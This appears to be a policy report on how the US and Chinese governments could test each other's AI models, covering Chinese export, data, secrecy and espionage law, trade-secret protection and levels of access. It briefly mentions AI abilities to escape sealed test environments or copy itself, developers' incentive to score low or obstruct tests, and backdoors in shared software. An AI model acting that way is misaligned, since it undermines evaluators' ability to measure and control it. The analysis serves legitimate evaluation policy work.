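The first test matches the threshold in the American control on weights, which Washington formally removed a month later. ChinaTalk reported that no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached the threshold by 20 October, and that the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Four Chinese models met the second test, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. The third test is the hardest to predict because the draft doesn't name a ranking body, and a fairly weak model could qualify through heavy use.

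Two other groups of rules could cover a model of any size. The first concerns training data. Chinese law regulates "important data" and, more strictly, "core data", whose loss would do especially serious harm to the country. The draft would ban companies from exporting models trained on core data and require a licence to export those trained on important data.

A model could be exempt from the licence requirement if important data made up no more than 0.1% of its training data and its developer met further conditions, such as preventing the model from reproducing that data. For a model trained on 20 trillion tokens, the limit would be 20 billion tokens. Important data that anyone can legally obtain would not count against the model. Jincheng Tongda & Neal points out that the rule could apply even if the training data never left China.

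The second group covers AI with dangerous abilities. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, companies could not export AI that is highly successful at writing and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping sealed test environments or copying itself. They would need a licence to export AI that finds software vulnerabilities.

Government evaluators test for these abilities, so an American evaluation could produce the evidence for putting a Chinese model on the banned list. A developer hoping to license its weights abroad would then have a commercial reason to prefer a low score, in addition to any wish its government might have to hide what the model can do.

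The draft does not cover technology that is already public. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's cyber abilities in July, after its weights had been released, and the October proposal would not prevent another test like it.

### Prompts, training, activations and weights

The controls would apply when controlled technology moves from inside China to outside, according to MOFCOM's answers to reporters, which the Chinese technology site ITHome reprinted in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). A company would be exporting a controlled model's technology if it installed the model on machines abroad, but not if it offered the model to foreigners through an API (an interface for other software), a website or an app. A company that installs the model on its own cloud abroad could get an automatic licence.

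This is narrower than the limits officials reportedly discussed in the summer, which included overseas access to unreleased models. The ministry's answer doesn't distinguish between released and unreleased models, so on its wording American testers could prompt either from Washington. Jincheng Tongda & Neal caution that the exclusion covers only the service. If the company also sent the testers model files or controlled technical documents, it would need to assess those separately. Requests for the more detailed information in Charnock and colleagues' AL2 or AL3 could require such an assessment.

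Fine-tuning on the developer's machines would probably count as a service too, because the trained copy stays in China. This argument is weaker than the one for plain prompting, since under Chinese rules technology can also be transferred through technical services.

Internals access is harder to classify. The draft lists weights, important saved versions, source code, architecture design, and methods for training a model or making it run faster. It doesn't list activations, but these can reveal something about the architecture, as token probabilities did for OpenAI's models. Sharing a few probe scores probably wouldn't need a licence, but a developer that was asked for every layer's activations would have good reason to consult MOFCOM before sharing them.

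Lending CAISI a copy of the weights for testing is the clearest case of an export, because it would allow their use abroad. The developer would have to register now if the model was on the draft list, and would need a licence once the rules became final. Sending the weights to a guarded room in Singapore would also count as an export. The automatic licence for a company's own cloud might not apply, because the host and both governments would share control of the room.

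The catalogue's rules concern technology that crosses the border and have no general equivalent of the US deemed export rule, so an American who read activations on a screen in Beijing and took nothing home might not trigger them. China's separate Export Control Law, which covers military and dual-use items, does restrict what Chinese citizens and companies supply to foreigners, even inside China. The visit would also raise problems under the espionage law.

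MOFCOM promised automatic licences for open-source releases, joint research that uses foreign resources and work on international standards. According to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, these exports could go ahead once registered. The ministry didn't mention testing by a foreign government. The two governments might be able to present an evaluation as joint research, although a test meant to find out what a rival can do would fit that description poorly.

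### When test data becomes "important data"

Article 3 of the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, which includes weights, activations and test logs. That alone does not bar their export, because the strict export rules apply mainly to important data and personal information.

Local governments and industry regulators decide what counts as important data, according to Clifford Chance's *PRC Data Security Law* (2021). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, defines the term broadly, to cover any information whose leak could threaten the country's security, its economy, social order or the safety of the public, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Under Article 31 of the Data Security Law and the rules that implement it,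 a company must pass a CAC security assessment before sending important data abroad.

On that definition, almost any record of a model's skill at cyberattacks could count as important data. The CAC narrowed the duty in its Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-Border Data Flows, which took effect in March 2024. Article 2 lets a company assume that its data is not important unless a regulator has told it otherwise or published a list that includes the data. Logs of an ordinary mathematics test would therefore need no assessment, but logs showing how a model attacked a power grid would need one if an energy regulator had listed such information.

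Remote viewing can also count as an export. The CAC's guidance for applicants covers data stored in China that people abroad can search or download. Keeping activations in Beijing and giving American testers a login would not avoid the rule if the activations were important data.

The CAC has 45 working days to complete an assessment once it accepts an application, and it can take longer in complicated cases. The standard period is more than twice the EU Code's minimum period for testing a model. A company that needed an assessment would have to apply long before the model was ready, or get permission for a series of tests. Approvals last three years under the 2024 provisions, so permission for a series could work if the tests followed a fixed pattern.

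A company can comply with all these rules and still face a national security review. Article 24 of the Data Security Law lets the state review any data processing that affects or may affect national security, and the review decision is final.

### Personal information in prompts and training data

The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, also restricts transfers of personal information abroad. Under Article 38, companies have three main routes: a CAC security assessment, certification by an approved body, or a standard contract with the foreign recipient. If a company relies on consent as its legal basis, Article 39 requires each person's separate consent for the transfer.

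Under the 2024 provisions, the route depends on how many people's personal information a company has sent abroad since 1 January of that year. Most companies need an assessment once they have sent ordinary information on more than a million people, or sensitive information, such as health records, on more than 10,000. Smaller transfers of sensitive information need a contract or certification. Companies that send only ordinary information, on fewer than 100,000 people, need none of the three.

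An evaluator who only reads a model's answers would rarely come near these numbers, but one who asked for samples of the training data easily could. If American testers sent their own patients' records to a Chinese server, Article 4 of the provisions would let the developer send back the results without an assessment, provided it had not added personal information from China. American law could still stop the testers from sending the records.

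### Is CAISI a law-enforcement body?

Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving any data stored there, however ordinary, to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without approval from the competent Chinese authority (Zhou, Li and Chen, 2021). Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law has the same rule for personal information. A company that breaks Article 36 can be fined up to 5 million yuan and lose its business licence in serious cases.

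If CAISI counted as a law enforcement body, a Chinese developer would need approval to give it even a harmless test log. But CAISI has no power to investigate or punish anyone, and an office inside a standards agency isn't a law enforcement body on an ordinary reading of the term.

But CAISI is in the same department as BIS, which has its own criminal investigators. In July Kessler told Congress that CAISI does the kind of assessment on which BIS based its June order. A Chinese developer could reasonably fear that BIS would use CAISI's test results in a case against it. The Chinese term for law enforcement, *zhifa*, also commonly covers the work of administrative regulators.

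Beijing's objections to foreign inquiries extend to regulators as well as courts. On 19 August 2026 the Justice Ministry found that the EU had exercised improper jurisdiction in investigating the Chinese retailer JD.com under EU foreign-subsidy rules, according to a Shenzhen government trade bulletin. The ministry relied on China's regulations against improper foreign jurisdiction rather than on Article 36, and JD.com had not volunteered to be investigated, so the case is only a loose analogy for a voluntary test.

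CAISI is probably not a law-enforcement body under Article 36, but a developer would be unwise to rely on that without written confirmation. Article 36 would be more likely to apply if BIS staff took part in the test or had a right to its results. The agreement could exclude BIS staff, but a Chinese company couldn't check whether CAISI had passed the results on to them.

An agreement between the governments could settle the question. The *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), in the English text published by China Daily, says Chinese authorities handle foreign requests for data under the relevant laws and international agreements, but the provision doesn't name the competent authority. The Justice Ministry handles requests for evidence in civil cases. There is no known equivalent for AI evaluations, so an agreement would need to name one.

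Article 35 allows China's police and state security organs to obtain data for national security reasons after strict approval procedures, and requires the organisations holding the data to cooperate. The police or state security organs could therefore obtain an American evaluator's prompts from a Chinese company's server, even if the company had promised confidentiality.

### State secrets and espionage

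The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, covers information whose leak could harm national security or interests, including secrets in science and technology. A commercial model is more likely to be covered if its developer does classified work for the government or military, or trained the model on their material. Being powerful does not by itself make a model a state secret.

Article 64 of the revised law also protects "work secrets", information officials produce or obtain in their duties that isn't a state secret but would cause some harm if leaked. The CAC's records of how a model performed in the agency's tests could count as work secrets. American evaluators might have to request these records from the CAC, because the developer may not be free to share them.

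These rules could affect Chinese testers more than Chinese developers. If a ministry's questions about pathogens or attacks on infrastructure were classified, its staff would break Chinese law by typing them into an American company's interface. They would need unclassified questions or an arrangement that hid the questions from the developer.

The revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, puts a developer's staff at greater personal risk. Article 4 counts as espionage the theft, purchase or illegal provision of documents and data "related to national security and interests", even when they are not state secrets. The article covers Chinese people who act together with any foreign organisation, including those that aren't intelligence services.

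Since NSA staff have read records of CAISI's tests, an engineer in Beijing would want to know that it was legal to explain an odd result to CAISI's testers before doing so over the phone. The word "illegal" in Article 4 leaves room for official permission, but that permission would have to cover conversations as well as files. Without it, Chinese staff would probably say as little as possible, and the testers would lose their best source for interpreting a failure.

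### How the Chinese state gets access to models

The Chinese government already tests models made by Chinese companies. Article 17 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, requires developers of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). In practice, this covers most public chatbots.

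Developers apply through the CAC's local office. They submit a report on their own testing, a list of blocked words, a set of test questions, and test accounts so that officials can question the model themselves. Under Article 19, officials inspecting a service can also require the developer to explain where its training data came from, how staff labelled it and how the algorithm works. This is roughly the query access of AL1 on Charnock and colleagues' scale, with more information about training data than that level requires.

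The tests focus mainly on content. A 2024 technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee lists 31 risks, beginning with violations of "core socialist values" and including discrimination, breaches of commercial secrets and false information. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, from which staff draw at least 1,000 for the manual test. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

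A model could therefore give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. That may be sensible for a test of political and social content, but would be far too lenient for a test on biological weapons, where a single working answer could be too many. Registration shows that a model meets China's rules for public services, but it is little evidence of what the model could do for an attacker, or for the Chinese state, if someone removed its refusals.

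Article 2 of the registration rules exempts organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China, so a company could train a very capable model for internal use, or sell it only abroad, without registering it. The October 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), added provisions on AI safety and ethics but did not create a general duty to submit models for dangerous-capability tests before release.

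### Why CAISI has no single counterpart

No single Chinese organisation is publicly known to agree terms with companies, test models and deal with foreign testing bodies, as CAISI and UK AISI do. Several organisations each do part of this work.

| Chinese body | What it does | What it lacks as a counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Registers public AI services and can question the models | Its tests concern content more than dangerous abilities |
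| MOFCOM | Controls technology exports and takes part in the AI talks | It isn't a testing laboratory |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, with its research academy CAICT | Sets industry standards and runs industry tests | It has no known role in approving models before release |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and other research institutes | Study dangerous abilities, including cyber and biological risks | They can't require companies to take part |
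| China AI Safety and Development Association | Represents Chinese AI safety research abroad | It is a network of existing institutions |

From outside, the association looks most like a counterpart to CAISI. Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and other members launched it in February 2025. It could discuss test methods with CAISI now, and Bessent's November remarks would require nothing more. But it could not grant access to DeepSeek's unreleased model, because it has no authority over DeepSeek or the CAC.

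The split would also make it hard for Americans to grant access to Chinese testers. Contracts with CAISI name an office with a known mission and place in government. An American company would have to ask which Chinese body would hold the transcripts, and whether scientists, internet censors or security officials would read them. If Beijing named the CAC, the testers would come from the regulator that also polices political speech. If it named a laboratory, the testers might have the skills but lack the authority to protect the company's secrets from other parts of the state.

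Beijing could solve part of this by giving one institute a written mandate, even if only for a single test. The security services would keep their powers, including those under Article 35, but each side would at least know whom to call when something went wrong.

### Which access needs approval, and from whom

The table assumes that American government testers are evaluating a Chinese model and that the draft catalogue is adopted unchanged. Its entries are inferences from the rules, since no known case has tested them.

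| Access | Under the draft catalogue | Other approval that might be needed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and results for public models | Mostly outside | Usually none |
| Prompts to a model on sale | Outside | The Article 36 authority, if the testers count as law enforcement |
| Prompts to an unreleased or reduced-safeguard model | Outside on the ministry's wording | The same, plus the CAC if the answers contain important data |
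| Fine-tuning on the developer's machines | Probably outside | The same |
| Probe scores and other small summaries | Probably outside | The same |
| Full activations or detailed technical documents | Unclear; a MOFCOM licence if they reveal controlled technology | The CAC if they are important data |
| A copy of closed weights | Registration now for listed models; later a licence, or a ban for some | The CAC if they are important data |
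| Published weights | Outside | None |

On paper, then, a Chinese company could grant the first five kinds of access without an export licence, but it would almost certainly ask the government first. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Beijing can stop companies from releasing weights "through legal or other means", and infers from its restraint that it has not yet considered the releases an unacceptable risk. Officials could be much more worried about a private account for the American government than about weights that anyone can download.

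MOFCOM would be the natural agency to ask, since it announced the first AI dialogue with Washington in September and proposed the export controls three weeks later. If the two governments agreed on a test, the ministry could add evaluation to the cases that qualify for an automatic licence. That would satisfy only the catalogue's requirements, and the developer would still need written assurances under the data and espionage laws, which other agencies enforce.

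## Trade secrets and the developer's consent

Even if both governments approved a test, the model would still belong to a company, so a government can promise a rival only the access that its companies accept or its law can compel. An American or Chinese developer could probably show its secrets to foreign testers without losing its legal rights to those secrets, but enforcing those rights against a foreign state would be much harder. The most useful precedent comes from chemical weapons inspections, for which Congress made the US government liable if international inspectors leaked a company's secrets.

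### What counts as a trade secret

US federal law protects almost any kind of business or technical information, including designs, methods and code, if it meets two conditions in the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021). The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret, and it must have economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't easily find it out by proper means. A developer's weights, architecture, training methods and unpublished test results could qualify.

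Chinese law has nearly the same test. Article 10 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law protects commercial information if the public doesn't know it, it has commercial value, and its owner has taken suitable measures to keep it confidential. *Anti–Unfair Competition Law (Revision)* (Wei, 2025) prints the current text, in force since October 2025, beside the older one.

China's market regulator added detail in rules that took effect in June 2026. The rules, as translated in China IP Law Update's *China’s State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Regulations on the Protection of Trade Secrets* (2026), list data, algorithms and code among the technical information that can qualify as a trade secret. Even the results of failed experiments can have commercial value. A legal commentary on Mondaq concludes that AI training datasets and records of an algorithm's development can now be trade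 secrets.

However, the rules are weaker than they look. China IPR's *New Trade Secret Protection Rules in China* (2026) points out that they rank below a statute and can't extend its scope. They govern enforcement by officials, which Chinese and foreign companies have rarely used.

Publishing a model's weights ends their secrecy in either country, but the training data and methods behind them can remain secret.

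### Would a foreign test weaken the claim?

Showing a trade secret to someone who has promised to keep it doesn't normally end its legal protection. Brundage and colleagues note that companies routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers under controlled terms.

Giving a foreign government access could weaken a developer's position in a later trade-secret lawsuit against someone else. Suppose an engineer left an American developer and took its architecture to a start-up. The start-up's lawyers could argue that the developer hadn't taken reasonable measures to keep the design secret, because it had already shown it to a foreign government that no American court could restrain. The developer would answer that it had limited access to named testers, logged everything they did and bound them to confidentiality in writing. That answer seems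 strong enough if the testers viewed only a few activations in a guarded room, but it would be weaker if the developer had sent a full set of design documents to Beijing.

A Chinese developer would have clearer guidance on how to protect its trade secrets. Article 9 of the 2026 rules lists measures that count as suitable, including confidentiality agreements, written requirements for visitors and, for cross-border work, tiered access and activity logs. American courts decide case by case which measures are reasonable, so an American developer would be less sure before the test whether its own were enough.

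The agreement should say that the developer consents only to testing, because misappropriation in US law includes using a secret without the owner's "express or implied consent". It should also forbid reverse engineering, which US law does not treat as an improper way to learn a secret. Otherwise, an evaluator who worked out a model's width from token probabilities might claim to have done so lawfully. The Chinese rules allow reverse engineering only of products obtained through public channels, and a private test account isn't a public channel.

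If the evaluating government published a trade secret, the secret would lose its legal protection, whatever the agreement said. The developer might have a claim against whoever leaked it, but it could no longer stop competitors from using the information.

### Protection from officials, at home and abroad

An American company that shares its secrets with CAISI has several protections. The *Trade Secrets Act* makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets they learn through their work, unless the law authorises it. Offenders lose their jobs and face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. US public-records law exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from mandatory disclosure. The company may also have a contract with the agency, and it can complain to Congress if the agency mishandles its secrets.

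The Trade Secrets Act protects the secrets of any company, so a Chinese developer would benefit from it when dealing with CAISI. But it binds only US officials and a few others who work for US agencies. It wouldn't bind a Chinese official testing an American model, and it might not bind a private contractor working for CAISI.

China's closest equivalent is narrower. Articles 19 and 37 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law require market regulators to keep the secrets they learn in investigations, and provide for disciplinary action if they don't. These articles don't cover staff of the internet regulator or a state laboratory, who would be more likely to test an American model.

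In the Phase One trade agreement of January 2020, China promised to prohibit unauthorised disclosure of trade secrets by "government personnel or third party experts or advisors" (quoted in Morgan Lewis' *IP Protection in the US–China Trade Deal*, 2020). The promise covers official proceedings, such as criminal cases, and might not cover a voluntary model test. The United States and China could still reuse the agreement's definition of confidential business information. According to Nixon Peabody's *Phase 1 of the trade deal* (2020), the definition includes any information of commercial value whose disclosure would probably cause substantial harm to the owner's competitive position.

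These protections weaken once a foreign state holds the secret. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act generally shields foreign states from lawsuits in American courts. It has an exception for commercial activity, but a government safety test probably wouldn't qualify. The evidence would also be abroad, and Article 36 of China's Data Security Law could keep the test team's records out of an American court.

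The rival's officials would also have duties to their own country. Article 6 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law forbids Chinese state bodies from supporting unfair competition, which on paper should stop a ministry from passing an American design to a Chinese company. But under Article 15 of the 2026 rules, lawfully disclosing trade secrets to state bodies to safeguard national security generally isn't an infringement. A Chinese tester could rely on that article when handing material to the security services. A Chinese developer would face a similar risk at CAISI because CAISI has ties to the US intelligence agencies. The Trade Secrets Act wouldn't stop CAISI from sharing the developer's secrets with those agencies if another law allowed it.

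### Commercial loss and national-security loss

The table lists what a competitor would pay for at each level and what a state might gain. Its entries are inferences from the earlier sections.

| Access | What a competitor would pay for | What the granting state could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts to a released model | Answers to train on, which customers can already collect | Little |
| Prompts to an unreleased model with reduced safeguards | An early view of its strengths, and answers before anyone else has them | Direct help with attacks or weapons |
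| Fine-tuning | How quickly the model learns new tasks | A version trained for a dangerous task |
| Internals | Clues to the model's size and design | Knowledge of how to defeat its safeguards |
| Technical documents and conversations | Training methods, data sources and failed experiments | Methods that could speed up military AI |
| A copy of the weights | The whole product | All the model's abilities, permanently |

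Commercial and national-security losses often occur separately. A launch date may be worth a lot to a competitor and nothing to an army, whereas a correct answer about making a pathogen has almost no market value but could lead to deaths. A company can be compensated with money for a commercial loss, which usually fades as newer models appear, but the public can't be compensated for a national-security loss, which may not fade.

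A developer can therefore agree to risk its own commercial secrets, but it can't accept a security risk on the country's behalf. Its government would have to decide that separately, probably through export licensing. Conversely, a government might judge that showing activations to a rival posed no security threat, while the company knew that they would reveal a year's work on its architecture.

### Borrowing safeguards from audits and mergers

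Auditors and possible buyers routinely sign non-disclosure terms. These work because the signer has assets and a professional reputation to lose and can be sued in a local court. Between rivals, each government and its testers would have to sign, and the governments would have to agree in advance to arbitration in a third country. Neither government would find it easy to let outsiders judge its officials.

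**Clean teams.** Two companies that plan to merge are still competitors until the deal closes, so antitrust law limits what they can tell each other. They often give sensitive material, such as prices and customer lists, to a small "clean team", usually including outside lawyers and consultants, which reports only its conclusions to the executives. An evaluating government could likewise let a few scientists see the activations and send only agreed scores to the ministry. But government scientists may not be able to refuse if their security services ask for the raw data, whereas a merger team can refuse an executive. Scientists from a third country could refuse, but both governments would have to trust them.

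**Time away from industry.** American law bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if one of the company's top financial officers worked on the company's audit at that firm within the previous year. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for AI auditors who move in either direction between auditing and industry. Part of the concern is the knowledge people take with them. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who review several companies could inadvertently pass unwritten know-how between them. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Trade Secret—Defined*, information an employee has memorised can be a trade secret but a person's general skills are not, and the two are hard to separate in practice.

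A two-year ban on working for an AI company would discourage testers from selling what they had learned, but wouldn't stop them from giving informal advice. It would also do little if the testing body built models. Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of the more likely Chinese testers, develops its own models.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers appoint one person as a liaison to coordinate an evaluation, as companies do for outside assessments in other industries. In an evaluation between rival governments, the liaison would also keep testers from talking informally with engineers and record every request for information. A Chinese liaison would need written permission under China's espionage law before explaining anything technical.

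The findings also need protection. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving company boards, and sometimes regulators, the full audit report while publishing a redacted version. They also suggest using AI to summarise material too sensitive to share directly. This could work for design documents, provided the evaluator trusted the AI.

### Government indemnity

None of these safeguards compensates a company after a leak. Buyers and sellers in mergers often promise to cover each other's losses, but a better precedent for a foreign inspection is the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under this treaty, international inspectors can visit private chemical plants in the United States. Congress worried that they might take trade secrets home, and in 1998 it set out what would happen next (U.S. Code, Title 22):

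1. The company notifies the US government that it intends to sue, and waits a year. During that time, the government must seek redress through diplomacy and other means.
2. The company then sues the United States in the Court of Federal Claims. The government can't plead immunity.
3. The company has to present initial evidence that an inspector took or revealed its information without authorisation. The government must then disprove the claim. One thing the court considers is whether the technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection.
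4. The government may try to recover the money. It can sue a foreign country that refuses to pay for an inspector who acted at that country's direction.

The law also requires sanctions of at least ten years on people responsible for a leak that the United States had to pay for. Countries that knowingly encouraged such a leak face sanctions of at least five years, though the president can waive these.

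An AI version would be better for a developer because the developer would face its own government in its own courts and wouldn't have to prove everything with records held in Beijing. The rule about technology appearing elsewhere fits AI well. If a rival model with the same unusual design appeared a few months after a test, that would be evidence of a leak, though weak evidence, since competitors often reach similar designs independently.

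The sanctions would have less force against China because one of the main penalties is an end to American arms sales, and China is already under a US arms embargo. The cost to the US government could also be very large if the secret were a frontier model's weights, and the money would cover only the commercial loss.

In the U.S. chemical weapons law, *Confidentiality of information* exempts companies' information from public-records requests. But the government must give that information to the international inspectorate or other member states where the treaty requires it, according to the text on Counsel Stack. A bilateral AI agreement could be stricter and keep each company's information within the test team.

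### What developers have said, and what governments can compel

Anthropic has taken the firmest public position of any American developer. On 4 September 2025 it barred sales to organisations more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places where it doesn't sell, such as China, "regardless of where they operate". Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argued that Chinese law can force such firms to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, and also raised concerns about military use and distillation. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* reported that no major US AI company had made such a change before. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the revenue at stake in the hundreds of millions.

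All three objections apply more strongly to a Chinese government evaluator, because it would belong to the state that Anthropic fears could compel its customers. Anthropic would have to make an explicit exception. OpenAI sells to some Chinese-owned companies outside China, which suggests that it objects less to Chinese ownership itself, but selling a released model to Alibaba's Singapore unit is very different from giving a Chinese ministry access to an unreleased one.

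The position of Chinese developers has to be inferred mostly from their actions. Those that publish their weights have been less open with their training data, and they might resist a request for that data more than a request to test the model.

Companies on both sides would complain that their government gained access to the rival's models by opening up its own companies' models, while the companies bore the commercial risk. Indemnity would reduce that imbalance but not remove it.

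The US government could not simply order an American developer to take part, because CAISI's access is voluntary. Compelling a developer would require a statute like the chemical weapons law, under which the Commerce Department can obtain warrants to inspect private plants. That law also forbids the government to make companies give up constitutional rights in return for contracts or benefits. Commerce does have informal leverage, as its June letter to Anthropic showed, but that letter blocked access, so it does not show that Commerce could force a company to grant it.

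Beijing has more ways to press a Chinese company, but it has less freedom with American ones. In the Phase One agreement, it promised not to require or pressure American companies to disclose sensitive technical information unnecessarily, according to USTR's *Phase One Agreement Technology Transfer Fact Sheet*. Pressure would also produce worse tests. An unwilling developer could answer questions slowly, leave tool faults unrepaired or supply an early version of the model, and the evaluator would struggle to tell obstruction from ordinary delay.

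## Which levels rivals could grant each other

Washington and Beijing could plausibly let each other's testers query an unreleased model, with a cap on messages, once they had agreed how to test. Deeper access looks much less likely. Fine-tuning would require the evaluating government to hand over sensitive answers, internals access would show a developer's design to a rival state, and nobody can take back a copy of the weights. Neither government has announced a plan to grant even query access, so these judgments are inferences. Research on scientific cooperation between rivals offers the most useful framework for weighing each level.

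### Four risks of working with a rival

In April 2025, Bucknall and colleagues described four ways in which working with a rival on AI safety could harm a country:

- The work could advance the global frontier, making AI more capable everywhere, including at dangerous tasks.
- It could help the rival in particular and so shrink the leading country's advantage.
- It could expose sensitive information about other strategic matters, such as weak points in a power grid.
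- It could give the rival an opening for harm, for instance by letting it hide a backdoor in shared software.

They considered these risks in four kinds of joint work: methods for verifying claims about AI systems, written protocols and standards, shared infrastructure such as software and computers, and evaluations. They judged verification and protocols easier for rivals than infrastructure and evaluations, but did not advise against trying the harder two.

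Verification was rated favorably because the two sides can limit it to claims they both already know. For example, a method for confirming how much computing went into a training run probably wouldn't make anyone's AI better. Protocols mostly consist of shared knowledge, and neither side needs access to the other's systems to draft one. Evaluations are harder because a technique that brings out a model's best performance in a test can also improve the product. They can also require secret information about the subject of the test. Joint testing may give each partner privileged access to the other's models and test systems, and either partner could tamper with them.

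This ranking covers fields of research, so it doesn't directly show which level of access a government should grant. It also partly depends on the two sides working together. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish collaboration, in which rivals pursue a goal jointly, from coordination, in which they pursue it separately and in parallel. Two governments could test each other's models in parallel, each with its own questions and software, and exchange only the results. Neither would then need access to the other's test systems, although each developer would still see every prompt sent to its model.

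The ranking suggests starting with verification. An evaluator who can't confirm which model answered will struggle to interpret a low score, so better verification would make every level of access more valuable. The two governments would also have to agree on protocols that define basic terms, such as what counts as a solved task, before either could use the other's results.

### The levels side by side

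The first table shows how the four risks apply to each level. Entries marked with a dagger (†) are based on a published source, and the others are inferences.

| Access | Advancing the global frontier | Helping the rival in particular | Exposing sensitive information | Opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared test methods only | Little† | Little, unless they include elicitation techniques† | Little, if both avoid security topics† | Little, though each side may push standards that suit it† |
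| Query access, safeguards on | Little† | Answers to train on† | The evaluator's questions† | Little beyond what customers could do after release |
| Query access, safeguards reduced | Little† | Answers with fewer refusals | The evaluator's questions† | Direct help with an attack |
| Fine-tuning on the developer's machines | Little | A version trained for a dangerous task | The evaluator's correct answers | Ways around the safeguards† |
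| Internals, read remotely | Some, if design ideas spread | Clues to the model's design† | The evaluator's probes | The evaluator's code runs beside the weights |
| A copy of the weights | A lot, if the copy leaks | The whole model | Little from the evaluator | Every ability, with safeguards the holder can remove |

The first row and the view that evaluation does little to advance the frontier come from Bucknall and colleagues. The other marked entries come from Anthropic's accounts of distillation and of what it learned from customers' prompts, Carlini and colleagues' attack on OpenAI's models, and Charnock and colleagues' warnings about fine-tuning.

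The second table covers the practical side. Its legal entries assume that neither government has issued a special order.

| Access | Can the granting side take it back? | Hurdle in US law | Hurdle in Chinese law | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared test methods only | It can stop sharing but not recall documents | Little for published methods | Usually none | US, UK and Singaporean test of Llama 3.1 in 2024† |
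| Query access | It can close the account but not recover the answers | None under older official advice†, but Commerce can block access by letter† | No export licence on the ministry's wording†; data and espionage laws may still apply | UK and US institutes' tests of unreleased models† |
| Fine-tuning | It can delete the trained model but not recover the answers | Probably as for query access | Probably as for query access | OpenAI's fine-tuning service for customers† |
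| Internals | It can stop the runs but not erase what testers learned | Perhaps a release of technology | Unclear | Goodfire's agreement to study OpenAI's models during training† |
| Weights on a guarded machine abroad | Yes, if nobody has tampered with the machine | An export | Registration now for listed models†, a licence or ban later | Google's enclave trial in 2026† |
| A copy of the weights | No | An export, though no published control covers closed weights† | Registration now for listed models†, a licence or ban later | None known between governments |

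The biggest jump in risk comes within query access, when the developer reduces the safeguards. The rival might then get help that no customer could obtain, whereas before it had early use of something close to a commercial product.

The guarded machine is hard to place between internals access and a full copy. In principle it exposes less than hosted fine-tuning, because it can hide both the evaluator's questions and the developer's weights. But it depends on chips that both countries trust, and no such chips exist.

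### The case for starting with limited query access

The argument for starting with capped queries has three premises, each partly true: the test would answer a question both governments ask, the two sides could limit what leaks, and either side could stop.

Both governments say they worry about criminals and terrorists misusing AI. To test how much a new model would help such people, evaluators need roughly the version the public will get, so the developer can leave the safeguards on. To learn what the model could do for the rival's army, a government would need the safeguards off, and the rival would have strong reason to refuse.

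The common ground may be narrower than the official statements suggest. The Chinese state's safety tests have mostly concerned content. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that Chinese authorities had started to build a benchmark that addressed concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations, or false statements that a model presents as fact. Cyberattacks are probably the clearest overlap, since Beijing's October draft would ban exports of AI that is very good at writing and running malicious code.

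Finding out what criminals could do with a model also requires different tests in the two countries. A criminal who uses a closed American model has to get past its safeguards, but one who downloads a Chinese open-weight model can train its refusals away. If the Chinese developer planned to publish the weights, American testers would therefore need a version with reduced safeguards. Terms that gave both sides only models with full safeguards would make the American test less useful.

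Limiting the number of answers that leak is easier than limiting their value. A cap on messages would keep the exchange much smaller than the alleged distillation campaigns, but a single answer that exposed an unknown flaw in widely used software could be worth more than thousands of ordinary ones. Testers could reduce that danger by setting tasks only on practice computers with invented flaws, so that the solutions worked nowhere else. The developer could watch the traffic and close the account if the prompts strayed from those tasks. A cap on messages would not protect the evaluator's questions, however.

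Being able to revoke access protects the government that grants it, but also makes the arrangement fragile. Political scientists use the term "confidence-building measures" for voluntary steps that reduce secrecy between rivals. An essay in War on the Rocks (2026) points out that states can easily abandon such measures. In 2023, for example, Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement.

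AI access could end just as quickly if the two countries fell out over trade. Their current trade truce has a January deadline, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Testers would struggle to plan around an account that might close mid-run. A withdrawal could still be informative, because departures from agreed behaviour can serve as early warning, according to the War on the Rocks essay. If a developer had allowed tests for a year and then refused one just before a major release, the other government would have reason to look more closely.

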